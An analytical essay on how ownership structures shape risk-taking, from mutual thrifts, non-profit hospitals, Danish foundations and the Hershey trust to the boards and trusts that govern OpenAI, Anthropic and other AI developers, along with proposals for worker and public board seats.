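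Cautious managers may prefer to run mutuals, so a better test is to compare thrifts before and after they switched from one form to the other. Esty (1997), in *Organizational form and risk taking in the savings and loan industry*, found that thrifts that converted to shareholder ownership in the 1980s put more money into risky assets, and that their profits became more variable. Esty's *A case study of organizational form and risk shifting* (1997) describes two thrifts that were similar until 1983. One adopted a riskier strategy only after it converted, and made large payouts to its controlling shareholders before it eventually failed.

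These conversions are good but not conclusive evidence that ownership matters. A mutual can't sell shares to raise money, so a manager who already plans to expand into riskier lending has a reason to convert. In that case, the conversion makes the riskier lending possible but isn't the reason for it.

### Why mutuals are cautious

Deposit insurance gives shareholders a reason to gamble. Suppose a thrift has 100 in assets, 90 from insured depositors and 10 from its owners. It can make a loan that is equally likely to gain 20 or lose 30.

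| | Loan succeeds | Loan fails | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shareholders | +20 | −10 | +5 |
| Deposit insurer | 0 | −20 | −10 |
| Total | +20 | −30 | −5 |

The loan loses money on average, but shareholders want it because the insurer bears most of the loss. The manager of a mutual can't keep the 20 and may lose their job if the thrift fails, so they turn the loan down.

Customers have little to do with that decision. Balla and colleagues explain that depositors usually don't vote or sign their votes over to management, and that trustees at some savings banks choose their own successors. Insured depositors also have little reason to monitor the bank. The insurer benefits because the people in charge protect their own jobs, so nobody on the board needs to care about the insurer.

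The same freedom can make managers lazy or overpaid. Simons (1992), who studied thrifts in New England, describes an argument that managers of mutuals choose safe projects over riskier, more profitable ones, so converting to shareholder ownership should raise both risk and profit. The evidence on efficiency is mixed. Balla and colleagues cite research by Mester, who found that mutual thrifts in California were inefficient in 1982, but that by 1991 shareholder-owned thrifts were less efficient on average.

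### Non-profit hospitals and the same financial incentive

A non-profit hospital can make a surplus but has no owners to pay it to, so one might expect it to spend more of its money on patients who can't pay and to care less about which patients are profitable.

Duggan (2000), in *Hospital Ownership and Public Medical Spending*, tested whether ownership affects a hospital's goals by studying a change in hospital financing that policymakers intended to improve care for the poor. The change gave public, non-profit and for-profit hospitals the same new incentive, so differences in their responses should reflect differences in their goals.

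Non-profit hospitals responded just as strongly as for-profit ones, and Duggan concludes that the people running them are no more altruistic. Public hospitals were the exception because they have a soft budget constraint, meaning the government behind them covers their losses and can take back their gains. If a county hospital earns an extra $1 million and the county cuts its subsidy by $1 million, its managers have little reason to seek the money. The extra public spending did not improve poor patients' health.

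Non-profit hospitals evidently pursued revenue even without shareholders. Their managers may want a surplus for new buildings, higher salaries or bigger reserves as much as shareholders want one for dividends.

If non-profit hospitals already behave like for-profit ones, converting them to for-profit ownership should change little. The Empire Center, a think tank that favours allowing for-profit ownership of hospitals, cites a 2014 study in the *Journal of the American Medical Association* that supports this. The study found that hospitals that became for-profit generally improved their finances, with no significant change in the quality of care or in the share of poor and minority patients.

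Public hospitals changed more when they went private. According to SIEPR, an economic research institute at Stanford University, Duggan and his co-authors found that admissions fell by 8.5 percent and full-time staff by about 8 percent. The number of employed physicians fell by 30 percent, while nursing staff did not change. This fits the earlier finding that public hospitals are the ones with different incentives. However, governments may be more likely to sell hospitals already in trouble.

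When a hospital stops admitting some patients, they may go to another. ScienceBlog reports that Garthwaite, Gross and Notowidigdo studied 359 hospital closures between 1987 and 2000 and found that nearly all of the unpaid care moved to nearby hospitals. American law also requires hospitals to treat emergencies even if the patient is uninsured. A hospital's unpaid care is therefore weak evidence of a charitable objective, since the law requires some of it and some depends on what neighbouring hospitals do.

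### Danish foundations

An industrial foundation is a non-profit body that has no owners and controls a business. Its charter usually combines a duty to look after the company with charitable aims. PhiLab's *Danish Industrial Foundations* lists the drug maker Novo Nordisk, the brewer Carlsberg and the shipping company Maersk among the firms such foundations control.

*Industrial foundations as long-term owners* (Thomsen, Poulsen and colleagues, 2018) compares 394 foundation-owned companies in Denmark with tens of thousands of others between 2003 and 2012. The table shows how the foundation-owned companies differed after adjusting for size, industry and profitability. The last three rows are scores between 0 and 1 that summarise accounting measures of long-term behaviour.

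| | Compared with all firms | Compared with large firms | Compared with family firms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equity as a share of assets | +11 points | +8 points | +6 points |
| Long-term financing | +0.040 | +0.045 | +0.040 |
| Long-term employment | No clear difference | No clear difference | No clear difference |
| Long-term investment | +0.016 | −0.028 | No clear difference |

Foundation-owned companies clearly rely less on debt. This affects their risk, because a company with more equity can absorb larger losses before it becomes insolvent. But there is little support here for the claim that foundation-owned companies invest more for the long term. They scored lower on investment than other companies with at least 100 employees, which is the fairer comparison because foundation-owned companies tend to be large. The investment score also measures research crudely, since it records only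 whether a company reports research spending, not how much it spends.

Foundation-owned companies live longer, but the comparison is biased in their favour. About 30 percent survive past the age of 40, compared with 10 percent of other companies. A founder might set up the foundation some 30 years after starting the company, so a company that fails at the age of ten never gets one, and its failure counts only against the other group.

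Looking only at companies that reached the age of 30 reduces this problem. By 60, about 30 percent of the foundation-owned companies had gone, compared with 80 percent of the others. The gap is still wide, but founders probably give foundations their sturdier companies. The measure also counts a company as gone if another firm absorbs it. A foundation that refuses every takeover offer therefore makes its company look long-lived, even if the company would have done better under a new owner.

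Family firms are the most useful comparison, because their owners also tend to keep them for decades. When foundation-owned firms are compared with family firms, the equity gap shrinks by almost half, and there is no significant difference in how often companies close or disappear in a merger. Selection, or long-term ownership of any kind, could therefore explain much of the apparent foundation effect. Thomsen and colleagues acknowledge that companies with a long-term outlook may choose foundation ownership rather than get that outlook from it, and they advise against making foundation ownership compulsory.

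Foundation-owned companies also score well on social and environmental ratings. IE University's *How Foundation Ownership Drives Sustainable Success*, by a co-author of the research it describes, reports ESG scores about 8 points higher than those of conventional firms across 28 countries. This is a correlation, and such scores can rise without pollution falling. Foundations also fund some of the research on foundations. The Carlsberg Foundation, for example, supports a project comparing foundation-owned companies around the world. This funding doesn't show that the results are wrong.

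### The attempt to sell Hershey

In 2002 a charitable trust that funds a boarding school for poor children tried to sell the Hershey chocolate company. The trust held about a third of Hershey's shares and 77 percent of the votes, and Hershey stock made up 57 percent of the trust's assets. Klick and Sitkoff (2008) reconstruct the attempted sale in *Agency Costs, Charitable Trusts, and Corporate Control*.

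The trust's dependence on one company had long made that company cautious. After the Second World War, Milton Hershey's successor was so worried that volatile cocoa prices could hurt the trust that he rationed chocolate instead of building new capacity, and had silos built to store a huge reserve of beans. The trustees also had reason to worry, since one bad decade for chocolate could hurt the school. In late 2001 the office of Pennsylvania's attorney general, Mike Fisher, reportedly urged them to diversify.

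When news of the planned sale broke on 25 July 2002, the share price jumped from $62.50 to $78.30. Residents of the town of Hershey feared for their jobs and organised a campaign called "Derail the Sale". Fisher, who was running for governor, opposed the sale and went to court. He argued that the public was the ultimate beneficiary of every charitable trust. The trustees replied that the trust existed to fund the school, and that its founding document gave them full power over its investments.

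The judge temporarily blocked the sale, reasoning that a buyer would probably cut jobs. On 17 September the trustees considered a $12.5 billion offer from the chewing-gum maker Wrigley, which promised to keep the local factories open. They voted ten to seven to reject it and every other bid. The next day the share price fell to $65.

Within two months, all seven trustees who had voted to continue with the sale were leaving, as were three who had voted against it. Four new trustees from central Pennsylvania replaced them. The state also changed its law to require a charity's trustees to consider how their investment decisions affect a community that depends on a major business.

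Klick and Sitkoff estimate that blocking the sale cost Hershey's shareholders $2.7 billion, including about $850 million for the trust. They go too far in treating this as a loss to society as well, because part of the price a buyer would pay could have come from cutting jobs, at the workers' expense. A buyer might also have overpaid, which would only have moved money from its own shareholders to Hershey's.

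Still, the campaign was an expensive way to protect jobs. The trust lost about $62,000 for every worker at the company. If a buyer would have cut one job in ten, the trust gave up about $620,000 for each job saved. The protection also did not last, since Hershey announced layoffs in 2007.

The case shows that people outside a firm can change its decisions without holding a board seat. But the town's residents could vote in a state election, unlike the schoolchildren. Like the mayors who chair German savings banks, Fisher had a personal reason to please local voters. He ran television advertisements claiming to have saved more than 6,000 jobs, but he lost the election.

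### Who disciplines the trustees?

Shareholders who dislike a board can vote it out or sell their shares to someone who will, but the children at the Hershey school can do neither. Klick and Sitkoff quote the judge and legal scholar Richard Posner, who wrote that for charitable trustees "the carrot is missing along with the stick".

Trustees with little to fear may leave a charity's money unspent. By 2005 the Hershey trust had grown to $8.8 billion, but the school had no more pupils than in 1963. At the school's later enrolment of 1,700, that was about $5 million per pupil. Even if the trustees stole nothing, the charity did less than it could have because they kept saving.

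In the United States, the state attorney general is the main check on a charitable trust, but this check is usually weak because supervising charities wins few votes. When a dispute does attract voters' attention, as in Hershey, the attorney general may put their interests ahead of the charity's purpose. The people who care most about a charity often can't take it to court. When the Hershey school's alumni association tried to challenge the trustees, a court ruled that it had no legal standing. The Capital Research Center's *Milton's Bittersweet Legacy* quotes the court as saying that the trust had never contemplated a "shadow board" of graduates.

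Lawmakers have tried to strengthen these checks. By 2008 almost half of American states let a donor, as well as the attorney general, sue to enforce a charitable trust. Newer legal codes also let courts change a trust's terms if its wealth has far outgrown its purpose. Federal law penalises most private foundations that hold a controlling stake in a business, but it exempts the Hershey trust.

Danish foundations may be better supervisors than this record suggests. Thomsen and colleagues found that managers normally leave foundation-owned companies less often than other companies, after adjusting for the number of managers at each company. But after a loss-making year, departures rose by about 0.11 managers per company, compared with 0.03 at other companies. The data don't show whether those managers resigned or were dismissed by the board, and the difference was not significant among large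 companies. Still, it is some evidence that a board with no owners above it can react to bad results.

A board with a charitable purpose may find financial goals easier to enforce than charitable ones. Annual accounts show any loss, and a company that runs out of money can't fulfil any purpose. Nobody publishes a comparable figure for the children a school could have taught but didn't. Trustees who watch the accounts closely may therefore protect the company well but neglect the charitable purpose.

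### When they start to behave like ordinary firms

The non-profit hospitals in Duggan's study behaved like for-profit firms without changing their legal form, because every hospital was offered the same payments. Competition could have a similar effect. A non-profit can provide unprofitable services only if donations, subsidies or profitable services cover the cost. If rivals take its most profitable customers, it has less to spend on unprofitable services.

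The need for outside capital is another source of pressure. Foundations that refuse to dilute their control must fund most of a company's growth from its own profits, so foundation ownership suits companies that already earn a lot of cash. Mutual thrifts faced the same limit until a 1987 law let them sell a minority stake to investors while a holding company that belongs to their depositors kept the majority.

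Balla and colleagues identified 67 of these hybrids at the end of 2006. The typical hybrid had less capital, grew faster and lent more for construction than the typical mutual, but it was more cautious on all three measures than the typical shareholder-owned thrift. Only one of the 67 failed in the housing bust. Majority control seems to have preserved much of the mutuals' caution, but one failure among 67 firms is too little evidence to be confident. The thrifts that sold shares may also have been the ones that wanted to grow.

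Outside investors can change how a hybrid thrift behaves even if they never win a vote. They expect dividends, which use up profits the thrift could have kept as a cushion against losses. The thrift can also start paying its managers in shares, and a manager who owns shares gains when a risky loan pays off.

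## Who controls the leading AI developers, and what have their boards done?

A non-profit foundation chooses OpenAI's directors, and trustees with no financial stake in Anthropic can choose most of its directors. There is no public record of either company's board, or of the trustees, stopping or delaying the release of an AI model. The clearest test of such a board came in November 2023, when OpenAI's non-profit directors dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, but staff and investors got him reinstated within five days.

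### OpenAI

OpenAI began in 2015 as a non-profit and added a for-profit business in 2019. In October 2025 it turned that business into a public benefit corporation. According to OpenAI's *Built to benefit everyone*, the non-profit, now named the OpenAI Foundation, controls the company and shares its mission of ensuring that artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI that outperforms people at most paid work) benefits all of humanity.

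The Foundation's shares were worth about $130 billion at the time, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI restructures under new foundation, Microsoft takes 27 percent stake*. It owns 26 percent of the company, slightly less than Microsoft, but only the Foundation can appoint and remove the company's directors.

The restructuring also changed who gains if OpenAI becomes enormously profitable. Investors' returns used to be capped, and the non-profit was to receive everything above the cap. Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* explains that all shareholders now hold ordinary shares with no cap. It cites the writer Zvi Mowshowitz, who argues that a fair exchange would have left the non-profit with more than half of the company. OpenAI points out that the Foundation will also receive extra shares if the share price rises more than tenfold after 15 years.

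Because the Foundation owns shares, it loses money if caution lowers the company's value. Its 26 percent stake is worth $130 billion, which values the company at $500 billion. If delaying a model reduced that value by 1 percent, the Foundation would lose $1.3 billion that it could have spent on charity. Its directors might still choose the delay, but they have a financial reason not to. The Hershey trustees were in a similar position because they depended on a single company to fund their school.

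The attorneys general of California and Delaware, who oversee charities, could have challenged OpenAI's restructuring. Under earlier proposals, the non-profit would mainly have given out grants and had little control over the business. OpenAI abandoned that approach in May 2025 after talks with both officials. Its final agreement with California confirms the non-profit's power over every board seat. Delaware's conditions require the company's directors to consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests, when deciding safety and security questions.

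The California agreement also gives the Foundation's Safety and Security Committee the power to halt a release, even if the model meets the company's own safety thresholds. Otherwise, according to Stokel-Walker (2026) in *As Anthropic Goes Public*, an internal group assesses a model's risks and recommends safeguards, and then Altman or someone he designates decides whether it is safe enough to release. The committee therefore has to step in to stop a model that the chief executive or his designee has already judged safe.

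Many of the Foundation's directors also sit on the company's board, so they would sometimes have to overrule a decision they had helped to make. Ellen Aprill, a scholar of non-profit law, told Stokel-Walker that it is hard in that position not to be "dazzled by the potential for profits". Two people, Zico Kolter and Paul Christiano, sit only on the Foundation's board. Kolter chairs the safety committee. Christiano, an AI safety researcher who once led alignment work at OpenAI, joined in September 2026 and attends the company's board as a non-voting observer. Both can review a release without having approved it as company directors, but they can't outvote the rest of the Foundation's board.

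### Anthropic

Anthropic was already a public benefit corporation when it created its Trust in 2023. *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* explains that this legal form lets directors weigh the public interest but does not make them accountable to the public. A director who ignored the mission might still keep the shareholders' support. Anthropic therefore gave people who would not profit from the company the power to choose most of its directors.

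Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document it filed before selling shares to the public, sets out five classes of stock.

| Class | Holder | Votes | Financial stake |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, founders and others | One per share, at most 49.9% in total on general matters | Yes |
| F | A company owned by the seven co-founders | 50.1% on general matters | No |
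| T | The Trust | Elects and removes a majority of directors | No |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters | No |
| N | Mainly business partners, including Amazon and Google | None, unless the law requires it | Yes |

The Trust chooses four of the seven directors. The founders' share usually determines who fills the other three seats, along with the outcome of almost every other shareholder vote. Issuing more stock does not dilute it. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, reports that each founder also owns about 240 million ordinary shares. Together, these make up roughly a tenth of the company, so the founders have about five times as much voting power as ownership.

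The founders have a personal financial interest. At the offer price of $83, each founder's shares were worth about $20 billion. Each has pledged to give away 80 percent, which would still leave them about $4 billion each.

The Trust does not fully control one of its four seats, that of the "designated" director, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic上市在即* (2026), a Chinese summary of reporting by TechCrunch. If the Trust nominates someone for that seat, or removes the person in it without alleging misconduct, the board's nominating committee can object and put the decision to a vote of employees. Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president and a co-founder, sits on that committee.

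In a serious dispute, then, the Trust can count on three seats and the founders on three, and the employees may decide the seventh. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust. They cannot choose all the directors, but they may be able to stop the Trust from getting a majority.

The Trust's appointees have also seldom been a majority of the board. The fourth, Vas Narasimhan, joined in April 2026, but another, Jay Kreps, resigned in May, leaving three Trust appointees on a board of six. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) notes that under the company charter in force before the listing, the chief executive, Dario Amodei, could break a tie. The trustees could have filled Kreps's seat, which was still vacant in late October, so they had more power than they were using.

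Trustees serve one-year terms and elect their own successors, although Anthropic's founders helped choose the first trustees. By late October four of the five seats were filled: Neil Shah, who runs a global health charity; Richard Fontaine, who heads a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, the former Federal Reserve chairman; and Christopher Stubbs, a physicist. None of them is primarily an AI safety researcher. Kevin Frazier, a law scholar at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that the structure is "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals". No outside body can vote the trustees out for neglecting the mission. Some of the charitable trusts and mutual banks share this weakness.

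The filing gives the trustees no authority over daily management or strategy, according to *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026). They act by choosing directors and giving advice. The charter described by loops entitled them to advance notice of certain actions, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model, which would give them time to object through the directors they chose. Frazier found nothing in the filing that requires the board to decide whether a dangerous model should be released.

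### Changing Anthropic's structure

Before the listing, converting the Trust's special share into ordinary stock required the consent of the Trust and of large majorities of several classes of shareholders. But the Trust's founding terms included what Anthropic called failsafe provisions, which let a large enough majority of shareholders change the Trust without the trustees' consent.

If such a change needed two thirds of the votes and the founders' special share counted, the founders would start with 50.1 percent and need about a third of the remaining votes. Public shareholders could not make the change without them. The actual threshold may be different, but an arrangement like this would protect the Trust from investors much better than from the founders.

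The founders' special share disappears if, for 90 days, fewer than three founders remain in the company that holds it. If no majority of the founders agrees on how to vote, the share's votes are divided in the same proportions as the Class A shareholders' votes. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report, adds that once the share has gone, directors will serve staggered three-year terms. Ordinary shareholders would then gain real influence over the three seats outside the Trust's control, but could fill only some of them in any one year. The Trust's right to elect directors has no end date.

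Anthropic listed on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026. It expected to keep about $117 billion from the share sales (Zinner, 2026, *Anthropic After the IPO*). Google and Broadcom, which both supply Anthropic, put in about $10 billion and about $1 billion of that. They gained little or no formal control, but Anthropic needs computing equipment and further finance, so it has to care what its suppliers and investors think. The listing also gives employees a daily market price for their shares, so they can see what a cautious decision costs them.

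### Google DeepMind and xAI

Google DeepMind belongs to Alphabet, where Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, hold a majority of the votes through shares that carry ten votes each. DeepMind has no separate body that chooses directors on behalf of the public. Its leaders spent years negotiating for a more independent legal structure, but Google ended the talks in 2021, according to the *Wall Street Journal*.

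SpaceX owns xAI (Axios, *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch*, 2026), and Elon Musk has long held most of the votes at SpaceX. xAI began as a Nevada benefit corporation but gave up that status by May 2024. A legal purpose offers little protection when the person who controls the company can remove that purpose.

A founder with a majority of the votes can accept lower profits for the sake of safety, and no investor can stop them, so founder control does not mean that Google DeepMind or xAI will take more risks. But if the founder changes their mind, nobody on the board has the votes to resist. At Anthropic, the founders have similar power over general shareholder votes, and the Trust exists partly in case they make a serious mistake.

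### Five days in November 2023

OpenAI's non-profit board had six members in November 2023. Altman was one, and the company's president, Greg Brockman, was the chair. The others were the chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, and three outside directors, Adam D'Angelo, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley. The board owed its duty to the mission, and investors had no right to replace the board.

On Friday 17 November, Sutskever and the three outsiders dismissed Altman and removed Brockman as chair. They said Altman had not been "consistently candid" with them but gave no examples. Brockman resigned the same day. Microsoft, which had committed about $13 billion to OpenAI, learned of the decision shortly before the public did.

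Over the weekend, Microsoft and other investors pressed the board to bring Altman back. They had no votes, but Microsoft supplied OpenAI's computing power and held a licence to much of its technology. Executives warned the board that the company might collapse. Toner replied that a collapse could be consistent with the mission, the *New York Times* reported. Very few company directors would say that, and it suggests that at least one board member was willing to put the mission ahead of the company's survival.

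The talks failed on Sunday night, and the board appointed Emmett Shear, a former head of the streaming company Twitch, as interim chief executive. Hours later Microsoft announced that it would hire Altman and Brockman to lead a new AI research group.

On Monday, employees circulated a letter threatening to follow Altman to Microsoft unless the board reinstated him and resigned. They wrote that Microsoft had assured them it had jobs for them all. More than 700 of about 770 employees eventually signed, including Sutskever, who said he regretted his part in the dismissal.

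The employees also had money at stake. Investors led by Thrive Capital had been preparing to buy staff shares at a price that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion, and the crisis put that sale in doubt. An employee who expected to sell $1 million of shares could have lost most of that money if the company collapsed. But many may have signed out of loyalty to Altman, anger at an unexplained decision, or reluctance to be the only one who refused. The letter doesn't show how much each motive mattered.

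Late on Tuesday the two sides reached a deal. Altman returned as chief executive, and Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board. D'Angelo stayed, and the technology executive Bret Taylor and the economist Lawrence Summers joined. Microsoft gained a non-voting observer. Altman regained his board seat in March 2024, after an independent review attributed the dismissal to a breakdown in trust, not to worries about product safety.

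That finding makes the episode weak evidence about how a non-profit board treats a dangerous model, since the directors were not trying to stop one. It is much better evidence about whether a board can enforce an unpopular decision. Nobody legally overruled OpenAI's board, but its decision failed because the staff could leave together and a wealthy partner that already had rights to the technology was ready to employ them. An AI developer loses much of its value if most of its researchers leave, whereas a steel mill's owners still have the mill if the workers quit.

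Anthropic's trustees could face the same problem if they appointed directors who dismissed Dario Amodei. Anthropic's employees own shares too, and they now have a vote on one director. The employees could just as well side with the trustees, especially if they joined the company because of its stated concern for safety. Either way, they have much more power than their formal voting rights give them.

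### The pause commitment

In 2023 Anthropic promised to pause training or release if its models became more dangerous than its safety measures could handle. In February 2026 it dropped the promise to pause unilaterally, arguing that if a careful developer stopped while others carried on, the least careful would set the pace and the world might end up less safe.

The argument depends on how competitors respond. Suppose, with invented figures, that a careful developer adds 1 percentage point to the risk of a disaster and a careless one adds 3. If the careful developer pauses, it removes its 1 point, but its customers and researchers may move to the careless one. The pause makes the world safer only if the careless developer's risk rises by less than 1 point. The safer a developer already is, the less it can reduce the risk by pausing. This calculation leaves out the possibility that a costly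 pause would persuade governments or competitors to act.

Anthropic seems to have kept to this position. Mowshowitz takes the October filing to mean that the company will not slow frontier AI development alone and wants any slowdown to cover the whole industry. He also reads its core business plan as using AI to build better AI, with a warning that competitors will win if Anthropic fails to do so.

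This position warrants some caution, because a company can use its competitors' behaviour to justify almost any step that keeps it in the lead. But anyone who thinks Anthropic should have kept its promise would also need to show that a pause by Anthropic alone would have reduced the total risk.

Dropping the promise is poor evidence of Anthropic's objective. Directors who cared only about profit would have dropped it because keeping it might have lost the company its lead, but directors who cared only about safety could also have dropped it if they believed the argument about competitors. A better test would be an offer by the other leading developers to pause together, with inspections to catch cheating. A safety-minded board would accept, even if the company lost a lot of revenue.

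The February decision also came before the Trust's appointees had a majority. Anthropic's policy required the board to approve changes and to consult the Trust first. The trustees evidently did not prevent the change, though they may have agreed with it.

### Has a board ever stopped a release?

AI developers have delayed releasing models. OpenAI withheld the full version of GPT-2, an early language model, for about nine months in 2019 because it feared misuse. Anthropic finished training the first version of Claude in 2022 but used it for safety research instead of releasing it at once. In July 2025 Altman postponed the release of a model whose weights anyone would be able to download, saying it needed more safety tests.

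As far as is publicly known, executives and researchers made these decisions without pressure from a board. The delays are evidence that a developer's leaders will sometimes make sacrifices for safety, or at least for their reputation, but they provide little evidence about whether a board would stop leaders who wanted to go ahead.

Toner said in 2024 that OpenAI's directors had learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter, which would have left them no chance to stop it beforehand. The safety committee now reviews major models, so it should at least hear of them before release. When the Associated Press asked Kolter in November 2025 whether the committee had ever halted a release or required changes to one, he declined to answer because its proceedings are confidential.

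The lack of a known veto doesn't prove that these boards have no effect. Executives might add safeguards because they expect questions from the committee. Similarly, candidates for German management boards often withdrew before a vote when worker directors resisted. But the public record would look the same if the committee were powerless. Distinguishing the two cases would require knowing what executives proposed, what the committee asked them to change, and what the changes cost. As Aprill told Stokel-Walker, these companies do not have to publish much about their governance.

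### Why four companies can't give a causal estimate

Even complete records would not show how much the unusual boards matter, because there are only four developers to compare. Suppose researchers ranked them by how cautiously they release models, and the two with unusual boards, OpenAI and Anthropic, came first and second. If boards made no difference and every ranking were equally likely, those two would still take the top two places about 17 percent of the time. The usual threshold for statistical significance is 5 percent, so no ranking of these four companies could meet it. With six companies, three with unusual boards and three without, a perfect ranking would only just reach 5 percent.

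Selection bias would remain even in a larger sample, because founders with different beliefs may choose different boards. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023), written by lawyers who helped design the Trust, traces it to the founders' commitment to social good and their belief that AI may soon be immensely powerful. People with those beliefs would probably run a more cautious company even under an ordinary board. If Anthropic behaves differently from xAI, the Trust may be the reason, or the founders may be responsible for both the Trust and the behaviour.

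Comparing a company with its own past avoids some of this, but too much else has changed. OpenAI replaced most of its board in November 2023, a year after ChatGPT set off a rush of investment and competition. If it released models faster afterwards, the new directors might have been the reason, or any board might have done the same under that pressure. Anthropic's Trust gained its majority in stages and soon lost it when a seat became vacant, so there is no single date to use for a before-and-after comparison.

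The developers also react to one another. If the Trust persuaded Anthropic to delay a model by three months, a competitor might use the time to test its own model more carefully, or might hurry to win Anthropic's customers. If the competitor became more cautious too, comparing the two companies would understate the Trust's effect. If it hurried, the comparison would overstate how much safer the Trust had made the industry.

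## What would new board seats change at an AI developer?

Giving staff or the public seats on an AI developer's board would probably change how the company treats jobs and pay more than how it handles the risk of a disaster. Employees know the technology well but often own shares in the company. Public appointees would own no shares, but they would depend on others to tell them about the risks.

Evidence from other companies suggests asking who elects any new directors, how many votes they have, which harms they would suffer themselves, what they know, and what they can stop.

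### Seats for staff

In *Ethical and Safe AI Development*, the sociologist Isabelle Ferreras (2025) proposes that AI developers have two chambers, like a parliament. Shareholders would elect one and workers the other. The chambers would choose the top managers together, and the workers' chamber could veto the company's main strategic decisions. Ferreras argues that AI changes too fast for outside regulators, who learn about a risk later than the people building the system. She therefore wants workers' ethical concerns to influence each decision about what to build.

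A veto makes every decision harder, including a decision to slow down. Suppose each chamber has a 60 percent chance of approving a risky release and a 40 percent chance of approving a pause, and the two decide independently. If both must agree, the chance of a release falls from 60 to 36 percent, and the chance of a pause from 40 to 16 percent. A company that wanted more caution could require both chambers to approve a release but let either one order a pause, which would raise the chance of a pause to 64 percent. Real chambers would agree more often, especially if the staff own shares, so the effects would be smaller.

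A staff chamber could also protect a chief executive whom the other directors no longer trust. Almost all of OpenAI's employees signed a November 2023 letter demanding Sam Altman's return, so their representatives would probably have refused to approve a replacement.

Ferreras also chaired the International High-Level Expert Committee on Democracy at Work, which advised the Spanish government on giving workers more say. The committee's *Towards a Right to Shape AI* summarises five proposals from its February 2026 report. Under these proposals, workers would fill a third of the board seats in firms with 50 to 1,000 employees and half in larger firms. The committee's model for the larger firms is Germany's coal and steel law, so shareholders would presumably lose the casting vote they have under the 1976 Act.

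The committee also wants works councils to have a veto over AI in the workplace, for example in hiring, monitoring and evaluating staff. This would matter most at companies that buy AI. A bank's works council could refuse a system that scores the bank's employees, but the veto would not obviously cover a developer's decision to sell that system to other banks.

A Spanish law could not directly change the boards of American companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic. But the committee also proposes higher taxes and less public support for companies that share little power with their workers, and Spain could apply those penalties to foreign companies' Spanish operations.

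### Half the stock for the public

US Senator Bernie Sanders introduced the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* in June 2026. It would make large AI companies give half their stock to a public fund. The bill covers companies that earn more than $200 million a year from advanced AI models, data centres, computing equipment or robotics. A company with other lines of business, such as Google, would have to separate its AI business from the rest.

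The companies would pay in new shares. The American Action Forum's *An End to AI Competition* explains that a company with 100 shares would issue another 100 to the fund. Someone who owned 10 percent of the company would then own 5 percent.

A commission of seven would vote the fund's shares. The president would appoint the commissioners, with the Senate's consent, from lists drawn up by the Senate majority leader and the speaker of the House. At most four could belong to the same party. They would serve five-year terms, and the president could remove them only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. It is uncertain how well that rule would protect them, since President Trump has dismissed members of other agencies with similar protections.

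In *The Public Should Own Half of the Big A.I. Companies*, a newspaper article about the plan, Sanders promised the government "equal representation" on each board. The bill instead directs the commission to win as many seats as its shares allow, which could be all of them. Under the usual American rule, the candidates with the most votes win. If the commission casts all its votes, which are 50 percent of the total, and the other shareholders cast only 40 percent, the commission's candidates win every seat.

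The bill could cause a deadlock at Anthropic. The fund would receive half of every class of stock, apparently including the special class that lets the Long-Term Benefit Trust choose four of the seven directors. The Trust and the commission would then have equal votes on those four seats, and the bill has no rule for breaking a tie. A reform meant to increase public control could weaken the trustees whom Anthropic appointed to protect the public. OpenAI would have the same problem if the OpenAI Foundation's power to appoint directors also comes from a special class of shares.

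The bill would change both who chooses directors and what duties those directors have. The commission's directors would have to promote worker welfare, public safety, fair competition, environmental sustainability and financial solvency. Shareholders could not sue them for pursuing these goals at the expense of profit. But the bill does not rank the goals, and the directors might use most of their influence to protect jobs. Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026) reports that Sanders gave preventing widespread job losses as an example of what the directors could do.

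The commission might also lack technical knowledge. A summary of the bill, also titled *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, lists a commissioner with expertise in AI safety, but the bill requires only experience in developing, deploying or governing AI, so a former sales executive might qualify. Nobody who had worked for a covered company in the previous two years could serve, and commissioners could not take a job at one for five years after leaving the commission. These rules make it harder for companies to win commissioners over, but they exclude many of the people who know the newest models best.

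BillTrack50's *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* (2026) lists no action on the bill since its referral to the Senate Finance Committee, and Roll Call judged it unlikely to pass while Republicans control Congress.

### Public majorities, councils and golden shares

Abdul El-Sayed, who ran for the US Senate in Michigan, supports Sanders's bill but wants a guaranteed public majority on the board. Under his campaign's plan, *First, Do No Harm*, public appointees or elected directors would hold "50%+1" of the seats at every frontier AI company, or four on a board of seven. Each company would also have to become a public benefit corporation with "First, Do No Harm" in its charter. Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta would have to sell any controlling interests in frontier developers.

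OpenAI and Anthropic are already public benefit corporations, so the board majority would change them more than the new charter would. The majority's effect would depend on who chose the directors, which El-Sayed leaves open. Directors appointed by a president would probably follow that president's priorities. If the public elected them, few people might vote, and AI companies could spend heavily on the campaigns.

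The Collective Intelligence Project's *Shared Code* lists smaller steps that developers could take. A company could give its staff shares with extra votes, as the biotech firm Ginkgo Bioworks did in 2021 with ten votes per share. It could set up a council of experts and members of the public with a seat on the board. Juries of specialists could score the severity of test results when it is unclear whether a model has crossed a threshold. A trust with a permanent purpose could own the company, or an outside body could hold a "golden share" that lets it block certain violations of the company's mission.

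A golden share is a constraint in the sense used earlier. If its terms forbid only the release of models that help people make biological weapons, the holder cannot use it to block a model that is dangerous in another way. Broader terms would cover more dangers but lead to more disputes about what the terms mean.

*Put AI Under Social Ownership for Social Purposes* (2026), in the socialist magazine Jacobin, also favours purpose trusts, because different trusts could pursue different public aims. It presents them as an alternative to state ownership, which might not produce the results its supporters want while the very rich have so much political power. But trustees can be hard to hold to account, as the Hershey case showed.

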